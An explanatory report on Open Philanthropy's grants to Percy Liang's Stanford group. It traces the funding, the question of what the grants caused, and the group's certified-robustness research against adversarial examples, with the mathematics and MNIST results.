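# Open Philanthropy's grants to Percy Liang's Stanford group and the group's path to evaluating foundation models

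## Who the parties are and what the terms mean

Percy Liang is a computer science professor at Stanford University who works on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Starting in 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid him and his students to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The group (Liang, his students and postdocs, and the staff of the projects he leads at Stanford) began with proofs and experiments about why models fail. It later built public tests for commercial language models and graded the companies behind them on what they disclose. Liang also came to argue for models that anyone can download. It is hard to establish how much of this the grants caused, partly because Liang was already a successful researcher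 interested in reliability when the first grant arrived.

### Liang's work before 2017

Liang studied at MIT and received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011. Much of his early research was on semantic parsing, which converts an ordinary sentence into a formula that a computer can execute. For example, a question about rivers in Texas becomes a database query. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Percy Liang* lists four awards between 2014 and 2016, including a Sloan fellowship and a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation.

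He also had funding for AI safety research before 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended $255,160 for his project on predictable AI. Kumar (2016) reproduces the proposal in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*. In it, Liang identified three faults in the machine learning of the time. Models learned to match the outputs in their training data without learning the reasons behind them, developers prepared them for only one set of conditions, and they kept giving answers when conditions changed because they could not detect the change.

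He proposed minimax optimisation to address the narrow preparation. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on one body of data, while minimax training minimises its highest error across a range of conditions it might meet. He proposed addressing the shallow learning with methods that infer the hidden process behind the data, and the unnoticed failures with checks that run while the system operates and switch it to a fallback when an assumption breaks.

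In a 2016 paper from the project, Khani and colleagues described a program that answers a question only when every model consistent with the training data gives the same answer, and otherwise abstains. If the correct rule is among the models under consideration, the program is never wrong when it answers. Nobody can be sure that this condition holds outside a controlled setting, but the method did work on a standard set of questions about US geography. Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, quotes Liang explaining the everyday motive in an interview: "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" When a user asks how many painkillers to take, he would rather the system admit that it does not know.

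### Open Philanthropy and its programme on AI risk

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, a month after it recommended its first large grant to Liang's group. Its records usually use the word "recommended" because its staff investigate and choose the grants, but most of the money has come from Tuna and Moskovitz. On 18 November 2025 it announced that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and put its total giving with the couple at over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The grants to Liang's group between 2017 and 2024 all predate the new name.

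In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made risks from AI a priority within its work on global catastrophes, and that year it added $1,186,000 to an FLI grant competition that Elon Musk had funded. FLI chose 37 teams (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Liang's was among them, so he was drawing on a pool that included Open Philanthropy money before Open Philanthropy gave him a grant directly. Its staff also had interests close to his. The research directions that Open Philanthropy found promising in the competition, "though with low confidence", included calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and robustness to changes of context.

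Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the fuller case for the programme in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put at least a 10% chance on "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He worried about misuse and about accidents, which might happen because programmers specified a goal badly or because a system failed to detect that its situation had changed and carried on regardless. The second cause is nearly the same as the problem in Liang's FLI proposal, but Karnofsky was writing about catastrophe, whereas Liang wrote about sensors blacking out.

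### Why the funder paid a mainstream professor

Few people at the organisations then working on catastrophic AI risk had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and researchers in that field had little incentive to think about catastrophe. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to take prominent roles in the work. He also feared that if a funder pushed lines of research without their support, the field might take the subject less seriously. Having a professor of Liang's standing involved made that somewhat less likely.

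Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who investigated the grant, made a more practical argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk to the effective altruism community. He thought good outcomes were much more likely if a profession had been arguing about the dangers of transformative AI for years before it arrived than if almost nobody had been working on them full-time. University machine learning already had people with the right skills, and money could supply most of the other things a field needs: professors who can host students, students who want the topic, and workshops where they meet. He expected such funding to help even if transformative AI came soon, because doctoral students arrive with most of the training they need.

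Another of Dewey's reasons was that a funder can measure whether a field is growing, but can't observe what would have happened without each grant. He conceded that growth might be the wrong goal. A field can gain papers and people without making anything safer, which matters when judging the results.

These arguments reappear in compressed form in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, its public account of the May 2017 grant. The grant was one of several to leading AI researchers, with three goals:

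- to build a pipeline of younger researchers
- to make progress on technical problems
- to establish AI safety further as a research field

Each goal needs different evidence. Careers are evidence about the pipeline, and published results are evidence about technical progress. Evidence that a field has been established, if there is any, would be in the behaviour of researchers who never received a grant. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021, it repeated the first two goals and left out the third, possibly just for brevity.

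Open Philanthropy recorded some disagreements with Liang over which problems were most important, and also that Liang had once changed Dewey's mind about a line of research that Dewey had doubted. It decided to leave the agenda open and continue the discussions. A small planning grant had already paid for some of them. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* gives the grant's purpose as freeing Liang's time for the investigation.

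In 2017, nobody could settle whether research on the failures of present-day models would help with far more capable ones. Liang thought he could make progress that experiments could verify, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy made a similar bet with a gift to Dan Boneh's computer security group, also at Stanford. It called the study of models' worst-case performance a promising way to ensure that they are "doing the right thing" in general, though a sceptic could accept all the experiments and still reject that conclusion.

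### Five technical terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Spammers do this when they write "fr3e m0ney", which a person can easily read but a crude filter misses. Dewey's example was the picture of a panda, altered to make an image classifier mislabel it. He added that such fragility is a simple illustration of AI failing to do what its operators want, and far from the whole problem.

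Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adults' voices may have to process a five-year-old's. No attacker is involved, so a defence against adversarial examples won't necessarily help. The cases in Liang's FLI proposal were of this type, such as a self-driving car that performs well in most conditions and then encounters a natural disaster.

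A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. For example, the same chatbot model can draft a letter, translate a menu and correct a spreadsheet formula. Liang's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) introduced the term in August 2021. CRFM is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which the university is merging with its data science initiative, according to SVDaily's *Stanford Merging AI and Data Science Institute* (2026).

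A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that results from different models are comparable. Like a driving test, it gives decent evidence about performance in ordinary conditions and weak evidence about unusual ones. Khani and colleagues' geography questions were a benchmark. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a 2024 grant to Liang's group for a benchmark measuring how well AI agents, meaning language models that can take actions on a computer, carry out cyberattacks.

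An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download. A small firm can run one of Meta's Llama models on its own machines, retrain it on its own documents and keep using it whatever Meta later decides. If a model is available only through a company's website, the company can change it or cut off access at any time. The term "open-weight" does not cover the training data or the code, which the developer may well keep private.

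### Four strengths of attribution

People who say that a grant "led to" a piece of research may mean any of four things.

Attribution by stated purpose credits a grant with work that the funder wrote into it. The record of a 2023 grant is a clear example. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* names Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), the group's framework for putting many models through the same tests, and says that the money is for one more engineer. Such a record is good evidence of what the funder intended, but it is no evidence that anyone did the work or used the grant to pay for it.

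They may mean that the researchers thanked the funder in the paper. Researchers write an acknowledgement after the work is done, when they know where the money went, so it ties the grant to an actual result. But they often thank several funders and seldom say who paid for what.

Or they may mean that the same people drew on the grant and wrote the paper. That is a weak connection when those people have many projects. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the 2017 agenda, so his name on a paper does not show that the paper was part of that agenda.

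In the last, causal meaning, the work would not have happened without the grant, or would have come later or turned out worse. Evidence for this has to concern what would have happened if the funder had kept its money. In its account of its 2015 gift to the FLI competition, Open Philanthropy considered two other ways the extra projects might have been funded. It thought they were very unlikely to have won money from the competition anyway, since Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million, but it thought it fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere. Only the second judgement bears on whether the research would have existed without the gift.

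A grant can match a paper in stated purpose, acknowledgement and staff without having caused it. Suppose a foundation gives a university laboratory $300,000 to study why image classifiers fail in fog. The grant pays a student called Ana, who writes the fog paper and thanks the foundation in it. But a government agency had already agreed to pay for the same study by Ana, and when the foundation's money arrived, the professor got the agency's permission to move its money to a study of glare. Without the foundation, Ana's paper would have come out in the same month with the same results. The foundation's grant made the glare study possible, but that study appears in none of the foundation's records, acknowledges only the agency, and is the work of a student the foundation never paid.

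Nothing suggests that Liang's grants worked this way, but an acknowledgment in a robustness paper doesn't rule it out, because he had other funders in 2017 and was already studying robustness.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- March 2015: Open Philanthropy makes risks from AI a priority cause.
- July 2015: FLI announces the 37 teams in its first AI safety competition.
- 6 May 2016: Open Philanthropy publishes Karnofsky's case for the AI risk programme.
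- March 2017: Liang receives the planning grant.
- May 2017: Open Philanthropy recommends its first multi-year grant for his group.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- August 2021: CRFM introduces the term "foundation model".
- November 2021: Open Philanthropy renews its support.
- April 2023: Open Philanthropy funds an engineer for HELM.
- July 2024: Open Philanthropy funds the cybersecurity benchmark.
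- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- May 2026: SVDaily reports the merger of CRFM's host institute with Stanford Data Science.

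## What grant pages and paper acknowledgements show was funded

Between March 2017 and July 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to Stanford, totaling $6,049,600, for work led by Liang. The figures below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which lists the same grants.

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $25,000 | none given | Liang's time while Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant |
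| May 2017 | $1,337,600 | four years | Research on AI safety and alignment by Liang and three graduate students |
| November 2021 | $1,500,000 | three years | Research on AI safety and alignment led by Liang |
| April 2023 | $250,000 | none given | An additional engineer for HELM |
| July 2024 | $2,937,000 | none given | A benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks |

Open Philanthropy earmarked the last two grants for evaluation, meaning the measurement of what models can do and how they behave. They come to $3,187,000, about 53% of the total, and nearly all of that is for the cybersecurity benchmark. Evaluation's share was 8% at the end of 2023, and it became a majority only because of that one large award late in the period.

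The group may have spent a larger share of the money on evaluation than was earmarked for it. Open Philanthropy described the $1.5 million renewal as support for research on "AI safety and alignment", which could easily include testing language models. The renewal was also the larger of the two general grants, averaging $500,000 a year against $334,400 for the earlier one.

Open Philanthropy described its HELM grant as paying for an *additional* engineer, so HELM already existed and had people working on it. The grant may have helped HELM grow or keep going, but it can't be the reason Liang's group started it.

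Unlike the others, the cybersecurity grant came through an Open Philanthropy call for benchmarks that would test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had asked Liang which problems he wanted to work on and why. By 2024 it had decided that it wanted benchmarks, and it left applicants to choose the task and design the test.

The first multi-year grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021, and CRFM introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, three months before the renewal. Liang and his colleagues must have done much of the preparation during the first grant, and some of them may have been drawing on its funds. But Open Philanthropy's published purposes for that grant did not include founding a research centre, and CRFM was founded too early for that to be a purpose of the renewal.

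### Grants to researchers near the group

The July 2024 award is the latest known award that names Liang. Open Philanthropy also paid several people who worked with or close to him, so the total depends on whether those payments are included.

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy made two three-year early-career grants of $330,792 each, to Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, for research at Stanford on adversarial robustness. Its description of Tsipras's grant named only him and did not mention Liang, so there is no good reason to treat the money as Liang's. Tsipras was already known for his work on the subject, having helped invent an attack that Liang's students used to test their own defences. Adding the two grants would raise the total to $6,711,184 and lower the share for evaluation to 47%, so evaluation received most of the money only if these grants are excluded.

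A third robustness grant that month went to another university. *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, an entry on the grant data site Longterm Wiki, lists the amount as $320,000 over three years and the recipient as Robin Jia. Jia and Liang had published together on adversarial examples in 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted its support for Liang to build a pipeline of younger researchers, so Jia's award could be seen as a sign that the pipeline was working or as a further cost of it, since the funder was now paying for both Liang's and Jia's research.

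Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford professor who has written papers with Liang, has also had substantial support of his own. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him, but not Liang, among the recipients of $14,459,002 in awards. Open Philanthropy also gave $880,000 over two years for a large experiment, led by Hashimoto, on whether AI agents can come up with ideas for machine learning research. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* records a further $1,922,145 for ways of measuring AI capabilities that are less easily distorted by a model's style or scale.

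The last two grants total $2,802,145, nearly as much as Liang received in total for general research. If Liang and Hashimoto thank Open Philanthropy in a joint paper, a reader cannot tell from the acknowledgement alone whose grant paid for it. This makes it harder to trace the money into the group's later work, much of which is on evaluation, a subject on which both men had grants.

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI research at Stanford after Liang's last known award. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record for April 2025 lists $743,500 for Christopher Potts, another Stanford professor, to study interpretability, or how models work internally.

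### What the two sides agreed in 2017

Open Philanthropy's account of the May 2017 grant is by far the fullest of the five. It asked Liang for a description of the problems he planned to work on, his reasons for thinking them important and how he expected to make progress. He intended to begin with some of these four topics:

- defending machine learning systems against adversarial attacks
- verifying the implementation of such systems, which means checking that the software really does what its designers intended
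- "knowing what you don't know", or building models that can tell when they are unsure
- supervision in natural language, where a person tells a system its goals through dialogue, in English or in a language engineered for the purpose

Most of this continued Liang's earlier work. His previous project for FLI included an attempt at the third topic, a program that abstained when its candidate models disagreed. His work on semantic parsing was a natural start on the fourth. Adversarial attacks were not new to him either. Kumar lists a June 2016 workshop among the FLI project's activities, and its participants discussed how to train classifiers that withstand attacks on their training data and on the inputs they later receive. Liang thought a research community was already forming around these questions.

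Open Philanthropy also recorded an argument from Liang that is closer to its own thinking about field-building. He expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to the risks of advanced AI, which might draw more and better researchers to work on those risks.

The project had about a fifth of Liang's research time and about three graduate students, a small team within a larger laboratory. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read the proposal and recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposed work. Open Philanthropy nonetheless wrote that it was "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests and values. Open Philanthropy described the disagreements only in general terms, possibly because Stanford staff read its account of the grant before publication,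 and did not specify which of the four topics the advisers doubted.

For oversight, Open Philanthropy planned a detailed conversation with Liang about every six months and a looser one about once a month if both sides had time. It wanted to know how the research was going, whether the team saw its problems differently, whether its priorities had changed and whether there was some other way to help. At the end of the four years, it would decide on renewal by asking

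- what its technical advisers made of the work so far
- what Liang proposed to do next
- how well his programme had brought students into the field

These are sensible tests, but Open Philanthropy set no threshold for any of them. It did not say how many students would be enough, or what kind of technical result it hoped to see by 2021. It also said in advance that it was optimistic about renewing. The most likely reason it could think of for stopping was that Liang might decide alignment research was a poor fit for him or his students.

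If a funder expects to renew a grant unless the professor loses interest, a renewal mainly shows that he stayed interested. This renewal is also some evidence that the advisers thought well of the research, since a very bad verdict would presumably have ended the grant, but a middling verdict could have led to the same $1.5 million.

### What the later announcements leave out

In its three-sentence announcement of the renewal, Open Philanthropy gave the amount and term, restated two of its goals from 2017, and noted its earlier support. It did not name a student or a result from the previous four years, say which of the four topics had gone well, or mention whether it and Liang had come any closer on the questions they had disagreed about.

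The description of the HELM grant is also three sentences long. The description of the cybersecurity grant is two, though that grant was more than twice the size of the one Open Philanthropy described at length in 2017. The decision to keep funding Liang's group is the only assessment on the grant pages of what the group did with the money. The advisers may well have written proper evaluations for internal use, and a funder isn't obliged to publish them. But Open Philanthropy told readers in 2017 exactly which judgements it would make, and those judgements are not in the public record.

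None of the five grant descriptions includes a budget. Universities usually keep part of a grant for overhead, and computing can take another large part. Without budgets, outsiders can't work out how much of the $6,049,600 went to salaries and student support, which they would need to know to estimate what the pipeline cost.

### The earlier money from the Future of Life Institute

FLI awarded Liang $255,160 through the 2015 competition, which Elon Musk funded and to which Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. How much of Liang's award came from Open Philanthropy depends on how the competition worked.

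Nearly 300 teams applied. Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to turn away promising projects if it had only the $6 million available from Musk. Around May 2015, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives then attended the panel's final selection meeting in late June, where they concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money. They settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

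Open Philanthropy's contribution also let FLI fund shorter projects despite a restriction on Musk's donation, which FLI had to pay out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally wanted the same amount each year, so approving many short projects would have used up the early money and left nothing to spend the later money on. Many of the teams that FLI asked to spread their work over a longer period agreed to do so.

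Open Philanthropy contributed about a sixth of the $7,186,000 pool, which paid for additional projects. If the panel ranked Liang near the top, Musk's donation would have covered his $255,160 grant in full without Open Philanthropy's contribution, but if he was close to the cut-off, the whole grant depended on it. FLI kept the details of the selection private, so we can't tell how much of the grant Open Philanthropy was responsible for. Crediting it with a sixth, roughly $42,000, is almost certainly wrong, because the extra money funded extra projects rather than a share of every project.

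Kumar credits two 2016 papers to Liang's FLI project. Khani and colleagues wrote one on abstention, and Jacob Steinhardt and Liang wrote one on estimating a model's error rate without correct answers to check it against. FLI drew up this list, so it is a funder's claim about its own grant, but it is more specific than anything Open Philanthropy published about results.

Someone who added up each funder's successes from its own announcements could easily count the same research twice. In an interview that FLI published in 2018, Liang described influence functions, a method for tracing a model's prediction back to the training examples that produced it. FLI presented the interview as part of a series on its grants, and credited Musk and Open Philanthropy with funding them. By then, Open Philanthropy had also been funding Liang directly for some months.

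### Whom the researchers thanked

Acknowledgements connect Open Philanthropy's money to particular results in the robustness research that followed the 2017 grant, though always alongside other funders. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, one of the best-known papers of the period, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a small neural network together with a proof of a limit on how much damage an attacker can do. A sequel in the same year extended such proofs to networks that other people had trained. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) came later. It trains a model to do well on whichever group of examples it handles worst.

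| Work | Funders named |
|---|---|
| Two papers of 2016 on abstaining and on estimating error | FLI, in its own list of the project's publications |
| Preprint of the certified defence by Raghunathan and colleagues | None |
| Sequel on certifying other people's networks (2018) | FLI and Open Philanthropy in part; the Hertz Foundation and the US National Science Foundation for one of the researchers |
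| Group DRO (2019) | Open Philanthropy; Toyota Research Institute; a Stanford fellowship for one student and a Facebook fellowship for another |

The certified defence preprint has no acknowledgements, but this is weak evidence that the work had no outside funding. Researchers often leave acknowledgements out of a preprint and add them to the final version, because conference reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. The same three people wrote a sequel on the same problem and thanked both FLI and Open Philanthropy. At least one of these funders probably supported the earlier paper too, though the preprint doesn't establish this.

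The sequel is also the clearest case of shared credit. Its acknowledgements list partial support from both an FLI award and an Open Philanthropy award, without giving proportions. FLI had made its grant two years before Open Philanthropy's first, for a project with "robustness" in its title. Without Open Philanthropy's money, some of this research would probably have gone ahead on what remained of the FLI grant, perhaps more slowly or with fewer people.

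The acknowledgement for group DRO is plainer. The researchers stated that an Open Philanthropy award funded the work, without the qualifier "partially", and separately mentioned that Toyota provided funds to assist them. This is about as firm a link between grant and result as an acknowledgement can give. Yet group DRO doesn't obviously fit any of the four topics of 2017. The closest is robustness against attacks, but group DRO involves no attacker. It addresses the problem that a model with high average accuracy can still fail badly on a small group, such as photographs of waterbirds over land. Liang and his students evidently used the freedom Open Philanthropy gave them, and a reader who relied only on the list of topics would miss one of the grant's clearest results.

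Group DRO fits an older plan of Liang's, because it is a form of the minimax training he proposed to FLI in 2015. It minimises the model's loss under the worst possible mixture of the groups. Other researchers had also been working on such methods, so the idea did not begin with his proposal. Four years after the proposal, his group thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting the work, so both funders could claim some credit, FLI for backing the plan and Open Philanthropy for paying for the work.

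Open Philanthropy had said that its grant would support about three graduate students, but two of the students on group DRO had fellowships from elsewhere, as did one of the researchers on the certification sequel. A fellowship normally covers some or all of a student's tuition and living costs, so it is unclear what the grant paid for. It may have topped up the fellowships, covered computing and travel, or supported other students in the group. The acknowledgements would be accurate in any of these cases, but they wouldn't show that the grant was what allowed these students to work on robustness, since fellowships of this kind often let students choose their subject.

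### Who supports the Center for Research on Foundation Models

For the group's later work, Stanford CRFM lists four institutional supporters: Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and its host institute, HAI. Open Philanthropy is not among them. Companies can also support CRFM by joining HAI's membership programme.

CRFM's list of supporters omits Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for an engineer to work on HELM, one of the centre's main projects and an item in its website's menu. The most likely explanation is that the list covers supporters of the centre as a whole, whereas Open Philanthropy made its grants to the university for particular pieces of work under Liang. The omission suggests that Open Philanthropy was not a general patron of CRFM, and that people who describe the centre as its creation need other evidence.

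CRFM separately thanks eight companies for in-kind support. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Microsoft gave API credits, which let researchers query a company's models without paying the usual charge. Microsoft, Google and Together, a company that rents out computing power, gave computing time. Testing commercial models takes a great many queries, so the credits can be worth as much as another salary to an organisation that does it. The group was therefore getting help from companies whose products it evaluated. A company that disliked its results could stop the credits, but the group could then pay the public price, so it was less dependent on these companies than if it had needed their permission to use the models.

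Liang also had other philanthropic money by this time. Schmidt Sciences, a funder of scientific research, lists him under two of its programmes, AI2050 and AI Safety Science, and describes his current aims as making foundation models more accessible through open source and easier to understand through rigorous benchmarks. Open Philanthropy was therefore not the only backer of evaluation, openness and safety. Each additional backer makes it harder to argue that a given piece of the group's later work would not have happened without Open Philanthropy.

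In 2015 Open Philanthropy publicly asked itself what would have happened to the FLI projects without its money, but its account of the 2017 grant doesn't address that question. By then Liang held a post at Stanford and had a grant for related work. Without Open Philanthropy's money, his laboratory would probably have had different students working on different problems, or Liang would have given rather less than a fifth of his time to safety. The conversations planned for every six months would have produced about eight reports over the life of the first grant, each covering any change in the team's priorities. Those reports would be much better evidence of what the money changed than a paper's acknowledgements, but Open Philanthropy did not include them in its account of the grant or of its renewal.

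## Robustness research by proof and by controlled experiment

One aim of the 2017 grant was progress on technical problems, and the group's robustness research is the best evidence of that progress. Some of this research consists of proofs that no attack of a certain kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. For the rest, Liang and his students ran experiments in which they changed the data a model received, counted the extra mistakes, and tried different ways of training it.

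### Proving a limit on every small attack

In 2017, researchers would typically show that a new defence for image classifiers stopped the known attacks, and then someone would invent an attack that got through. Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to end this cycle with a robustness certificate, a proof that no attack of a stated kind, including attacks not yet invented, can push a model's error above a stated level.

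Raghunathan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network and can change each pixel of an image by up to a small amount, ε. Let f(x) be the network's score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one, given the image x. The network is right when f is negative, and the worst attack is the permitted image with the highest f. Trying known attacks gives only a lower limit on how high f can go, because a stronger attack may exist. An exact search could take hours for a single image, even on a small network. They therefore calculated an upper limit, a number that f can't exceed but may never reach.

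This is easy if the classifier only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has three pixels whose weights in f are 2, −1 and 0.5, the best attack raises the first and third pixels by ε and lowers the second by ε. With ε = 0.1, f rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. If f started at −0.5, it can rise only to −0.15, so the image is safe.

In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the weights in this calculation change as the attacker alters the image. The list of weights in force at a given image is the gradient of f. Some earlier defences kept the gradient small at the training images, but it could grow sharply a short distance away, which left room for attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues used the largest gradient anywhere within the attacker's reach:

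f(attacked image) ≤ f(x) + ε × G

G is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The inequality holds because f changes gradually along the line from the original image to the attacked one, and G limits how fast f can rise at every point on that line.

Finding G exactly is still too hard, so Raghunathan and colleagues calculated an upper limit for it in networks with one hidden layer, a single row of units between the pixels and the scores. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. Each unit therefore acts as a switch, and the image affects the gradient only by determining which switches are on. They looked for the combination of switches with the largest gradient, including combinations that no image could produce. Allowing these extra combinations can only raise the limit, so it remains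 valid.

The problem is now to choose a number between 0 and 1 for each switch (the list s) and a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel (the list t) so as to maximise

tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s

where W holds the weights from the pixels to the hidden units and v holds the weights from the hidden units to f. The numbers in t supply the signs that make every entry of the gradient count as positive. Because this formula multiplies unknowns by one another, a search can get stuck on a minor peak. It closely resembles max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets with as many links as possible running between them, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of max-cut.

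Goemans and Williamson had found a good approximation for max-cut in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues took a similar approach. They put all the unknowns, plus a constant 1, into a single list y and wrote the product of every pair in a square table, P = yyᵀ. The quantity to maximise is then a simple weighted sum of the entries of P. The difficulty is all in the requirement that P contain the products of one list of ordinary numbers. They dropped this requirement and kept two weaker ones: P must be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries could be products of vectors, and no entry on its diagonal may exceed 1. This turns the task into a semidefinite program, a type of problem that has no minor peaks and that standard software can solve. Every genuine table of products still qualifies, along with many others, so the maximum can only go up. The final limit is

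f(attacked image) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) × max ⟨M, P⟩

where M is a table built from W and v, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the entries of P weighted by those of M. M doesn't depend on the image, so one calculation for each pair of possible answers covers every image the network will ever receive.

### Training a network to have a good certificate

For networks that people had trained in other ways, the limit was usually too high to be of any use. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore trained a network to keep the limit low. Solving a semidefinite program at every step of training would have been far too slow, but they could use duality. The maximisation over P has a partner, its dual, which is a minimisation over a new list of numbers, c, and has the same answer:

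max ⟨M, P⟩ = min over c of [ D × λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0) ]

D is the number of rows in M, and λ⁺ is the table's largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a table of numbers stretches certain vectors without turning them, and computers can find the largest one quickly. Any choice of c gives a valid upper limit, and a better choice gives a lower one. The training program can therefore adjust c and the network's weights together in small steps and have a valid certificate at every step.

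Researchers had more often used adversarial training, which trains a network against a particular attack. The network can learn to resist that attack by becoming hard for it to search, while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Training against an upper limit instead penalizes the network heavily where the limit is much too high, so it tends to move the network towards weights for which the proof is accurate.

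### Results on handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network misread 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate guarantees that no permitted attack could raise this error above 35%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that raises f in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range, raised the error to about 15%. Two other networks, trained with simple penalties on large weights, had higher error under PGD alone than the certified network could have under any permitted attack.

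The true worst-case error lies between 15% and 35%. Either PGD was missing successful attacks or the proof was too pessimistic. The proof may have been too pessimistic for several reasons. For example, it allowed the impossible combinations of switches, and it used a single limit on the gradient for all images, even though real digits occupy a small part of the space of possible images.

Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed a similar defence and published it shortly after the first version of the Stanford paper. Their method used linear programming, bounding each hidden unit's output with straight lines and solving a separate problem for every image. They trained a network of the same size for Raghunathan and colleagues to compare with their own. Its certified error limit was 26%, better than the Stanford network's 35%, but its error under PGD was higher, at 22%, so neither network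 was clearly more robust. Each type of proof was nearly useless on the other group's network, giving limits of 99% and 93%. Kolter and Wong's method also worked on deeper networks, including one they trained to a provable error limit of 5.7%.

The Stanford paper was original, but the near-tie shows that even without it, the field would soon have had certificates that a network could train against. The grants' contribution was a different kind of certificate, and the semidefinite approach behind it led to further results.

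### The 2018 follow-up

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the approach to networks with any number of layers, including networks that were not trained for certification. It described each hidden unit exactly instead of bounding the gradient. If a unit receives x and outputs z = max(x, 0), then z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The third condition means that z is either 0 or x, and the first two mean that it is the larger of them. All three involve only the unknowns and their products, so the table of products from the earlier paper can include them for every layer at once.

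The table also records how hidden units depend on one another. Suppose one unit responds to the sum of two pixels and another to their difference. The attacker can't push both to their highest values with the same image, but the linear-programming method treats them separately and so allows both to reach those values at once. The semidefinite program rules out some of these impossible pairs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights, this advantage grows with network size.

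They compared the methods on 1,000 test images, again with ε = 0.1. The table gives the error under PGD and the upper limit on error from each type of certificate.

| Network | PGD attack | 2018 gradient certificate | Linear programming | Follow-up certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's, one hidden layer | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| Kolter and Wong's, one hidden layer | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
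| Four layers, adversarial training | 9% | does not apply | 100% | 18% |

The first row largely explains the gap in the original result. On the same network and images, a better proof lowered the limit from 35% to 20%, so at least 15 of the gap's 20 percentage points came from the looseness of the earlier proof. The last row is more important in practice. Adversarial training had produced networks that seemed robust, but earlier certificates gave almost no useful guarantee for them at this size of attack. The new certificate guaranteed that one such network would misread at most 18% of the images.

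Raghunathan and colleagues also examined the images that the network still classified correctly under PGD but that the certificate did not cover. The correct answer's margin under PGD was much smaller on these images, averaging 1.2 compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. A stronger attack might well cause the network to misclassify some of them, so the remaining gap between the PGD and certified results may partly reflect real weakness in the network.

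The new certificate took about 25 minutes per image to compute on a four-core computer, or more than 17 days for 1,000 images, while linear programming took about 5 minutes per image. The original certificate took roughly eight hours for an entire network, and training a network with it produced a nearly equivalent certificate without extra computation.

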